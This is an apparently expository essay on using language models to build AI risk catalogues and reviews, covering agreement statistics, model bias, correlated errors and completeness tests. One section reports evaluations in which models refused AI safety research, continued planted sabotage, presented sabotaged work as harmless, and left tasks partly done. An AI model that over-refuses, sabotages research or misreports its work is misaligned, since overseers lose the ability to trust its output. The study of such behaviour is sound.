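Average agreement can hide categories that people and models apply inconsistently. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used a language model to sort organisations' responses to AI incidents. The Jaccard index was 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of two human annotators, and 0.66 between the annotators. But for "conflict of interest protections", agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them, so a count for that category would depend heavily on who did the sorting.

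High agreement is even weaker evidence when people have seen the model's answers. For *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, a model proposed labels and experts revised them. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.74, but some of that agreement may come from both experts leaving the same suggestions unchanged. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), one person agreed perfectly with the model on one measure. The researchers suspected that this person had seen the model's labels, so they disregarded the score. They had tested one model once on two topics, and recommend at least a second run, a second model and five human raters per topic.

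### Reading the totals

A category's total can mislead even if every label is correct. In *Unmitigated?*, 85% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or competitive racing, although experts had judged these among the most severe risks. The totals measure what companies choose to write about, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to discuss discrimination but fewer reasons to tell investors that their industry is moving too fast.

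Totals from incident databases have a similar problem. A widely used product will produce more incidents than a rare one with the same failure rate, and journalists cover some harms more than others. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues could check this for self-driving vehicles because California requires companies to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles. They inferred which phase of a six-phase lifecycle the incidents were in, first from the AI Incident Database and then from the mandatory reports. The phases inferred from the two sources agreed hardly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.062.

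Ranking threats by their totals tends to favour those that are common, newsworthy or comfortable to admit. A total of zero may mean that the threat is rare, that nobody reports it, or that the model files it in another category.

### Categories proposed by a model

People can also ask a model to suggest categories, either to build a taxonomy or to check one for gaps. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports by British companies, using ten risk categories they had defined. To check whether they had missed any categories, they had a model invent its own labels for 100 passages about AI risks without showing it the original ten.

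The model returned usable answers for 96 passages and produced 107 different labels. Many were near-duplicates, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk". After people merged the labels, eight themes remained. Six matched the fixed categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones. The themes gave no sign that a category was missing.

The people who merged the labels did much of the categorizing. Without them, the same fraud might have a different label each year, and nobody could compare one year's reports with the next. Merging can also hide a new threat, because a label that appears once is easy to mistake for an odd wording of a common one.

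Four of the ten fixed categories (operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security) never appeared among the eight themes. So if Jaworski and Sutton had left environmental impact out of their taxonomy, this test would not have revealed the omission. Even a random sample of 96 passages has a 38% chance of missing a theme that occurs in 1% of passages.

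The sample wasn't random, either. It came from 30 reports by 15 large companies listed on London's main market. Companies write annual reports for shareholders, so the reports are unlikely to mention dangers that fall mostly on other people. The result supports using the ten categories for similar reports, but it doesn't show that they would be complete for a general catalogue of AI threats.

Sample size is a poor explanation for the absence of operational and technical failures, because the model found this risk in about 60% of the 2023 and 2024 reports that mentioned any AI risk when it used the fixed categories. Perhaps the people merging the free labels included it in another theme, or perhaps the model assigns the fixed category too readily. Either way, the risks identified in the same kind of text differed depending on whether the model received a list of categories.

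The fixed categories were also hard to apply. The model's labels had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 with the human reference labels, which is the score when a person chooses cybersecurity and regulation and the model chooses cybersecurity and reputation. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the disagreement to the model assigning more labels, many of them valid. But only one person made the original labels, and the team re-examined only those that differed from the model's, so any mistake that the person and the model shared stayed in the reference set.

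Tags for rare categories need particularly careful checking. Of the 474 passages used for validation, the model tagged 40 as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 tags were wrong. Without checking, they would have looked like an important discovery.

### How the MIT mitigation taxonomy used models

A mitigation is an action that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. People designed the taxonomy, starting by grouping the mitigations from four documents in several ways, including by who carries them out and which risk they address. They settled on a mixture of the stage in an AI system's life and whether the action is technical or organizational, then revised the categories three times to accommodate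 mitigations that did not fit.

The team had planned to rely heavily on models for the rest. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, an earlier and fuller account, the team used Claude models and ChatGPT o3 to extract mitigations from the documents. Claude models also suggested category names and recommended a category for each mitigation, with a confidence score and a justification. The prompt let the model list secondary categories or answer that none fitted.

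Partway through, the team found that the models had missed some mitigations, merged several into one and invented others. People then checked every extraction against the documents. A team member also reviewed each recommended category and either accepted it or changed it and recorded why. The team left 16 mitigations (2%) unclassified instead of forcing them into the nearest category.

Saeri and colleagues concluded that models could not reliably automate extraction but were more useful for recommending categories, because people reviewed all the recommendations. The human review is a good reason to trust the final labels, but it is little evidence of how accurate the recommendations were. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

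The number of mitigations in a category, such as 127 for "testing and auditing" and 9 for "model alignment", doesn't measure how important the category is. A document that divides its advice into many small steps adds more to the totals than one that gives the same advice in a paragraph. Two of the 13 documents, one from the American standards agency NIST and one from a British government department, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations.

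The "Risk management" category has 125 entries, partly because it is so broad. It includes assessing a laboratory's safety framework, applying a formal hazard analysis and checking AI products before buying them. The team thinks the category should be split, because a company could do almost any one of these things and claim to be managing its AI risks.

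## Biases of the model and errors that models share

When a model repeats a task, it makes some of the same mistakes every time, while others vary between runs. In Figalová and colleagues' review of gaze, for example, the first GPT-5.4 screening run missed 55 eligible studies. A second run found 15 of them but missed the other 40, and a third run would probably have missed most of those as well.

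A blind spot is an error that recurs because of how a developer trained the model. For example, a model that learned the word "alignment" mostly from papers about chatbots following instructions may reject papers that use it in another sense every time it screens them. Random errors come from chance in how a model picks its words, and they tend to cancel out over repeated runs.

A recurring error can come from an ambiguous criterion or an uninformative abstract rather than a blind spot. In the gaze review, however, the lead kept 46 of those 55 studies, so most of the abstracts apparently gave a person enough information to decide.

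Errors that recur in the same direction are a bias. If a model always rates risks two points too low, averaging ten of its ratings gives a steadier number that is still two points too low.

### A preference for AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) examines whether models tend to rate AI too highly, a bias that could matter when they review work on AI. The first version, from January 2026, describes three experiments.

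In one experiment, researchers asked 17 models for five recommendations on what to study, which industry to work in, where to invest or what kind of company to start. The 100 prompts never mentioned AI. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, put AI on 88% of their lists, usually in first place. The 13 open-weight models put it on 75% of theirs. These questions have no correct answer, and AI may well be a good choice for some people who ask them.

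The salary experiment did have correct answers, which came from official records. Models estimated the pay for 2,000 job titles, half of them in AI, and Trabelsi and colleagues compared the estimates with those records. They matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, place and industry. The commercial models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by about 10 percentage points more than salaries for the matched jobs, and the open-weight models by about 4 points more.

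The remaining experiment examined how 12 open-weight models represent phrases internally. Among 14 academic fields, "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest both to positive phrases such as "the leading academic discipline" and to negative ones such as "the most disappointing academic discipline". This suggests that AI is prominent in these models, not that they are biased in its favour.

In a revised version, Trabelsi and colleagues tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found the same tendencies in recommendations and salaries. When they changed only the job title in a description to an AI title, the salary estimate rose by about 10%, whereas the matched records justified a rise of only about 3%. They also replaced the experiment on internal representations with one in which models estimated how many students complete AI degrees. Relative to the true numbers,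 the models' estimates were 28% higher for AI degrees than for neighbouring computing degrees (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%).

None of these experiments asked a model to judge the dangers of AI. A model that overrates AI's prospects might understate its dangers, but it might also overestimate how capable AI will become and therefore how dangerous. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Bojic and colleagues, in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people did towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. But a model can answer a survey question positively and still summarize a paper on AI risk accurately.

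The recommendation experiment may be most relevant to the controls in a risk register. A model asked how to prevent a harm might suggest a second AI system to monitor the first when a human check or a simple rule would work better. The experiments didn't test for this, though it would be easy to do.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes of this bias. Training data often link AI with growth and innovation, developers tell models that they are AI assistants, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer ambitious answers. Most developers train their models in these ways, so switching to another company's model may not remove the bias. All 11 models in the revised version leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree estimates.

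### Risk ratings by models and by experts

Biased ratings in a risk register affect which threats get attention. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026), five models and 50 professionals rated the cybersecurity of a fictional technology company. They read the company's answers to 18 questions on matters such as backups and staff training, and scored the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The answers were mostly reassuring but showed some weaknesses.

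| Rater | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Senior staff and specialists (32 people) | 3.87 |
| All 50 professionals | 3.60 |
| Other professionals (18 people) | 3.12 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 |

The models and the professionals largely agreed on which answers were more worrying, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings. The models' lower ratings would therefore matter little to someone who only wanted a ranking, but a great deal to someone using a fixed threshold. If a company investigated every answer with an average rating above 3, it would investigate 15 of the 18 answers using the professionals' ratings and 3 using the models'.

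Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the company was fictional, so nobody knows the correct ratings. The professionals also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings was 2.44 points, larger than the 1.66-point gap between their average and the models'. Only 21 of the 50 worked in information security, and most of the others worked in areas like software or infrastructure. The best evidence that the models' ratings were too low is that senior staff gave higher ratings than less experienced staff. ChatGPT 5's ratings, unlike the other models', did not differ significantly from those of the less experienced group.

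Perhaps the models accepted the company's answers too readily. For instance, the company said that its inventory covered about 98% of its hardware. The models rated this answer 1.2 on average, while the professionals rated it 3.7. People who deal with suppliers may have learned to discount such statements. A model that rates the risks of an AI system from its developer's own safety documents could be similarly too trusting.

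In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared models' and experts' estimates of how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They split the risk into the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors for AI systems of increasing ability, discussed their answers and then revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same estimates while playing five experts with different backgrounds.

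For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the total risk is a product of the factors. If a model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each half the human estimates, its total will be an eighth of the human total. In the full calculation, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

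The 6% figure is therefore misleading when quoted alone. The tenfold difference also needs some caution, because a few very high human estimates pulled up the average. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and the nine who accepted may not be typical. The question is also about the future, so the lower estimates could prove more accurate.

The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than those of the human experts. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. A lack of diversity seems likely, since one model with five sets of instructions produced all the estimates. A risk register that used the spread of these estimates to measure uncertainty would understate it.

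The model also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one, although according to the prompt the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. A reviewer can catch this kind of inconsistency without knowing the true risk. The human experts also made mistakes, and one apparently ignored the figure for attacks without AI that all the estimates were supposed to start from.

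Both comparisons concern cybersecurity and used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about how current models rate AI risks in general. Their results are compatible with the LITMUS test, in which a plain model tended to say that risks applied even where they supposedly did not, because a model can list too many risks and still rate each of them too low.

### Does a model have a conflict of interest?

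A person who reviews the safety of an employer's product has a conflict of interest, even if they try to be fair. Some people argue that a language model is in a similar position when it reviews the dangers of systems like itself. For the model to distort a review out of self-interest, four things would have to be true:

1. The model favours some outcomes for AI systems like itself, such as avoiding restrictions or retraining.
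2. It recognizes that the review could affect those outcomes.
3. It changes its work as a result.
4. The people who rely on the review don't notice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has gathered evidence on several of these premises. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. The models' tasks included making an AI system less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rarely did.

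Some refusals seem to support the first premise, because the two models sometimes wrote that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and important to keep. But on average they refused about as often when the research concerned a different model as when it concerned their own, whereas self-interest would predict more refusals when the research could affect their own future. They also gave other reasons, for example that a person should approve changes to a model's training. A general objection to certain kinds of research explains this pattern better than self-protection does, although the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its behaviour.

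UK AISI found no sabotage in that first round and then ran a larger one, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. None of the models sabotaged the research spontaneously, and two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused to help. This is fairly strong evidence against frequent sabotage in such tasks, but weaker evidence against rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred at random would still have a 5% chance of completing 297 tasks without sabotaging any.

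AISI also gave the models a record of earlier work in which sabotage had already begun, to test whether they would correct or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, although its reasoning indicated otherwise. This supports the fourth premise, because someone reading only the finished work could have missed the problem. The situation was artificial, but models do take over work from one another in multi-agent research systems.

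All the models could tell AISI's scenarios from ordinary use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would have in real work. The tests did not include a literature review. The closest task, in the first round, was summarizing the results of experiments on different versions of a model. The results also may not carry over to newer models now in use, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

On this evidence, a deliberately distorted literature review is possible but unlikely, and refusals and unfinished work are more ordinary concerns. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help AISI's own researchers format text describing their test scenarios, so a model can refuse even a clerical task because of its subject. In the full paper on the second round, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. A refusal is easy to see unless the software counts it as a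 rejected paper. If an agent summarizes only 60 of 80 papers, reviewers may not notice the gap unless they count the summaries.

A model's account of AI risks could also be biased without the model wanting anything. AI companies benefit commercially if their products seem safe, and a company's training choices could make its model describe AI risks more gently, whether or not anyone intends this. A test for sabotage could easily miss this bias, because the model would be doing its work as well as it could. Researchers could test for it more directly by copying the job-title experiment. They would give a model the same incident report several times, changing only the name of the company responsible, and compare the severity ratings.

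### Why a second model is weak confirmation

Someone worried about one model's errors may ask another model to do the same work. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses a share *m* of the relevant papers, and their errors have a correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models miss exactly the same papers. The share that both miss is then:

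m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first part, m², is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the shared error. If each model misses 20% of relevant papers and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. So if the first model misses 20 of 100 relevant papers, the second will recover 8 of them, rather than the 16 it would recover with independent errors.

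| Correlation of errors | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 8% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 12% | 19.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 16% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Using more accurate models can reduce shared misses more than using less similar ones. If two models each have a miss rate of 20% and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they share misses in 12% of cases. Halving the correlation reduces this to 8%, while halving both miss rates at the same correlation reduces it to 5.5%. The same calculation applies to other errors, such as both models accepting a threat that doesn't apply.

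The gaze review gives a rough idea of how correlated errors are in practice. The two GPT-5.4 runs missed 40 of the same studies, out of 316 that were eligible. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 9 misses. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. The lead and the first GPT-5.4 run shared 9 misses, which is about what independent errors would produce. Their true overlap may be larger, because the team did not read every paper in full. Even so, the lead was a much better check on the model than a repeat run was.

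### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two runs of the same model can be expected to make similar errors, but different models also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

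*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for converting the correlation between judges into an effective number of independent votes. For *N* judges with correlation *r*, this number is *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation hardly helps, because even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

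Voting can still work well if the models' wrong answers differ, since the correct answer may then get the most votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions that several models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse, since weak models can outvote the best one when all votes count equally.

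At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper overstates this result by interpreting it to mean that the group "knows" the answer. If each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

The answer format affects how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same science questions, there were some that every model got wrong. On open-ended tasks, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often all the models failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Drafting a list of threats is also open-ended, so a team that consults five models may miss more threats than the correlations between pairs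 suggest.

Models also share errors in numerical estimates, which matters for the likelihoods in a risk register. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities and tended to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 after allowing for extreme values. Removing items with suspected mistakes in the answer key changed the shared error by only about 5%, so such mistakes probably explain little of it.

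*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller than it appears.

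Evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often gave very similar answers to 100 open-ended requests, sometimes sharing whole phrases. It counted two answers as similar if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of closeness in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas also passed this threshold, because both answered the same request. The models' actual answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real.

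The re-examination also found that answers reliably became more varied when the prompt changed. Someone drafting a threat catalogue could therefore ask separately about different victims, causes or stages of use. If two models name the same threat in answer to a general prompt, their agreement is weak evidence that the threat is important, because both may have listed the same familiar threats and left out rarer ones.

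### Choosing a different kind of model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors, which gives some support for picking a second model from another company. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models, so two strong models from different companies may each make few mistakes yet have many of them in common.

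In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and also used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

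Under the formula, the benefit is small because a lower correlation reduces only part of the overlap, and a less accurate partner can cancel the gain. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A reviewer would therefore do better to test particular pairs on items with known answers than to assume that models from different companies judge independently.

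Selecting models for diversity can still help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with equally capable groups. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority votes on all ten tests. The reduction was under one question per 100 on the MMLU-Pro test and 4.3 per 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Such failures to agree could be an advantage in a literature review, because people can use them to choose which papers to read themselves.

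### Models that grade other models

When one model grades another's work, it will approve a mistake if it has the same blind spot as the writer. *ThreatForest*, for example, used a panel of models to grade the threats and attack steps that its own models had drafted. Three graders had different instructions, and a fourth model could confirm or lower their scores but not raise them.

The graders came from the same model family as the system they were grading. To check them, the team gave a sample to a judge from another family without showing it the graders' scores. The judge's score was within one point of the graders' score on 97.6% of the judgements made on a five-point scale. This is an easy standard to meet, and the scores matched exactly only about half the time. The team cautions that this check would not detect blind spots that both families share.

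One of the main results is that the panel accepted 63% of the attack labels that a single model assigned from memory, compared with 29% of those assigned by the text-matching program in *ThreatForest*. The team acknowledges that shared blind spots could have inflated the 63%, because the model and the panel belonged to the same family. The gap is large enough that the model was probably still better, but how much better is uncertain. The team plans to have human experts confirm or correct the panel's judgements, but the published scores do not depend on that review.

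A different type of automated judge may make the same errors as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of system for scoring answers. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence. The paper does not establish why. The judges may have learned the same habits in training, or they may have applied the scoring rules more literally than the people who supplied the correct scores. In the second case, clearer rules could help more than another judge.

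Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. Depending on the set of claims, the method caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

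A reviewer could check a threat catalogue by asking each model whether a threat applies and, separately, whether it doesn't. Contradictory answers would mark entries for a person to review. But if two models had both learned to dismiss a threat, they would answer consistently and the check would miss the error.

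## Testing a review or catalogue for accuracy and completeness

Checking the entries in a review or catalogue can show which ones are wrong, but not what is missing. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that when papers are screened, checking the accepted ones, however many there are, can't put any useful limit on the number of relevant papers that were rejected. This is because the accepted papers would look exactly the same even if every rejected paper were relevant.

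A test of completeness therefore needs information from outside the finished list. Systematic reviewers have several ways to get it. Some work just as well for threats, but others require things a threat catalogue lacks, such as a set of rejected records.

### Reference sets

A reviewer who already knows some relevant papers can count how many of them a search or a model finds. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that screens papers with a language model. They chose the settings for Gemini 3.0 Flash using 1,993 records on animal models of depression, 280 of which earlier reviewers had marked as relevant. They then tested the model on five sets of records from guideline reviews on sepsis, where it missed 4 of 259 relevant papers. Testing on separate records matters because the settings that do best on one set do so partly by luck.

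A result like this holds only for the model that produced it. When the team ran nine more models on the depression records, none matched the original's recall of 96.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash found only 88.9% of the relevant papers, despite instructions to include a paper when in doubt. A team that switched to it without repeating the test would have missed nearly three times as many relevant papers. Lowering the passing score from 0.5 to 0.05 raised the newer model's recall to 97.5%.

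Small reference sets are weak evidence that a search is complete. If a search finds all four papers a team knew in advance, its recall could still be as low as 47% (at 95% confidence). It would have to find 59 out of 59 known papers to show, at the same confidence, that its recall is at least 95%.

Even this assumes that the known papers are a random sample of the relevant ones, but they are often the famous ones, which any search would find. The known papers also mustn't come from the search being tested, because it would then appear to find all of them.

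*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language models with Snyk Code, a program that scans software for security flaws, and used Snyk Code's own findings as the correct answers. As the paper explains, this is why Snyk Code scored 100%. A model that found a real flaw outside those findings would have received no credit for it. Testing a threat catalogue against the MIT AI Risk Repository could be similarly misleading if the model that drafted the catalogue had learned the Repository's categories in training.

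A reference set for threats can contain only what somebody has already found. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 real code changes with known vulnerabilities. Outside researchers working for rewards, hired testers and the company's own engineers had found these vulnerabilities, and each group tends to find some kinds more than others. The set also measures only recall, so an agent could report hundreds of false problems without lowering its score.

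A reference set can leave out a great deal. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as language models became better at finding them. Reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times as common. A tool that missed these newly reported bugs could still have scored perfectly against a reference set from 2025, which would not have included them.

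A team could test a catalogue of AI threats by checking whether it covers incidents reported after it was drafted. Older incidents are less suitable because the model may reproduce them from its training data. Even with later incidents, the test would not show whether the catalogue covers harms that have not happened yet.

### Systems with known flaws

Security researchers can also test a tool on a system whose flaws they know. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) did this for threat modelling, the process of working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. They used two deliberately insecure applications built for practice. AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 known vulnerabilities in the test, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer support agent, had 63.

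The team compared its own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. The team gave both tools diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the lists of vulnerabilities. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one of the threats the tool listed described it or the condition that made it possible.

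| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |
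| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities in the AI customer support system, while the best versions of ThreMoLIA covered all of them. A fixed library works poorly for kinds of products that are newer than the library. Extra documentation didn't always help ThreMoLIA, but combining the two results with documentation covered four vulnerabilities that the better one had missed.

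The comparison probably overstates ThreMoLIA's performance. One loosely worded threat, such as "an attacker exploits weak access controls", could cover several vulnerabilities at once. Adamov and colleagues also didn't count false positives, and treated threats without a matching vulnerability as valid. Both applications are public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. The team renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise the designs.

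This kind of test suits security threats to a particular AI product. It is much harder to use for a catalogue of AI risks in general, because nobody can build a small society in which all of AI's effects are known in advance.

### Planted items

A test that takes less work is to plant items with known answers in ordinary material. A team could add 20 relevant abstracts to the set a model is screening, or describe an imaginary AI product with several built-in dangers, then check which of the abstracts or dangers the model identifies.

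Models tend to find a smaller share of planted dangers when there are more of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files of code that contained one, three, five or nine known vulnerabilities. When a file had nine, the models typically found only three or four. In C code, for example, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one and 39% when each had nine. According to the paper, the models effectively stop searching after a few finds. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues report the same drop in a set of 20,000 files in *MultiVulnBench*.

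The models in *Beyond Single Bugs* are now old, and current ones may keep searching for longer. Still, a test with one planted danger could make a model look far more thorough than it would be on a real system with dozens. Planting several dangers would be safer, as would asking about each part of the system separately when drafting the real catalogue.

People can only plant dangers that they have thought of. The test therefore shows whether a model recognises a danger from a description, but it is weak evidence that the model would identify one nobody has thought of. A team could also test accuracy by planting a few threats that can't apply, such as a refund attack on a chatbot without access to payments, and checking whether the reviewers delete them. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted entries so that none stays in the published catalogue.

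### Two independent reviewers

In double screening, two people judge every record independently. This catches one person's mistakes only if the other doesn't make the same ones. Frequent disagreements are a sign that a criterion is unclear.

The extension by Kataoka and colleagues can hide each reviewer's decisions from the others. In its summary of the full-text decisions, a paper stays in if any reviewer accepts it, unless someone settles the case differently. The extension also flags papers that two reviewers rejected for different reasons. Flagging different reasons would be useful for threat catalogues too. Two people might delete the same threat, one because the system can't do what the attack requires and the other because no such incident has ever happened, and only the first reason is a good one.

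Hiding the model's answer is just as important if the model is meant to be an independent reviewer. When a person screens abstracts after the model, the extension shows the model's estimated probability that the paper is relevant, although it hides colleagues' decisions. For full texts, by default it highlights the passages the model used but doesn't show the model's decision. This is a reasonable compromise, though the highlights still influence what the person reads.

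Adding a second model helped only a little. On the depression records, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed 18 of the 280 relevant papers and GPT-5.6 missed 20. When the team kept every paper that either model accepted, 13 were still missing. If the two models had erred independently, they would have missed only about one paper in common.

Double screening also works well for judging entries already in a catalogue. Two people can separately decide whether each threat applies. But neither will notice a missing threat just by reading the list, so to find gaps, each person needs to write a separate list before they compare.

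### Capture-recapture

With two independent lists, a reviewer can also estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies this method, which dates from 1896, to literature searches.

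Suppose people list 60 threats, a model lists 80, and 40 are on both lists. The model found 40 of the people's 60, so it seems to find about two thirds of all threats. If its 80 threats are two thirds of the total, the total is 120:

60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120

The two lists together contain 100 different threats, so about 20 are on neither.

This simple formula can fail badly when the numbers are small. If a person names five threats and all five are on a model's list of 50, the formula gives a total of 50, as if nothing could be missing. Webster and Kemp derive a better estimate, where *A* and *B* are the lengths of the lists and *C* is the number of threats in common:

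missing threats = (*A* − *C* + 1) × (*B* − *C* + 1) ÷ (*C* − 2)

For five and 50, this gives about 15 missing threats, with a standard deviation of 22, so the lists contain too little information for a useful estimate. For the lists of 60 and 80, it gives about 23 missing threats, with a standard deviation of about 9.

The estimate assumes that every threat is equally easy to find and that being on one list doesn't make a threat more likely to be on the other. It also assumes that every entry is a real threat and that the reviewer recognises the same threat under different names. The table shows what the simple formula gives when some of these assumptions fail.

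| Situation | First list | Second list | In common | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and a model | 60 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Two similar models | 80 | 80 | 70 | 91 | 1 |
| People and a model, after removing 20 inapplicable threats from the model's list | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
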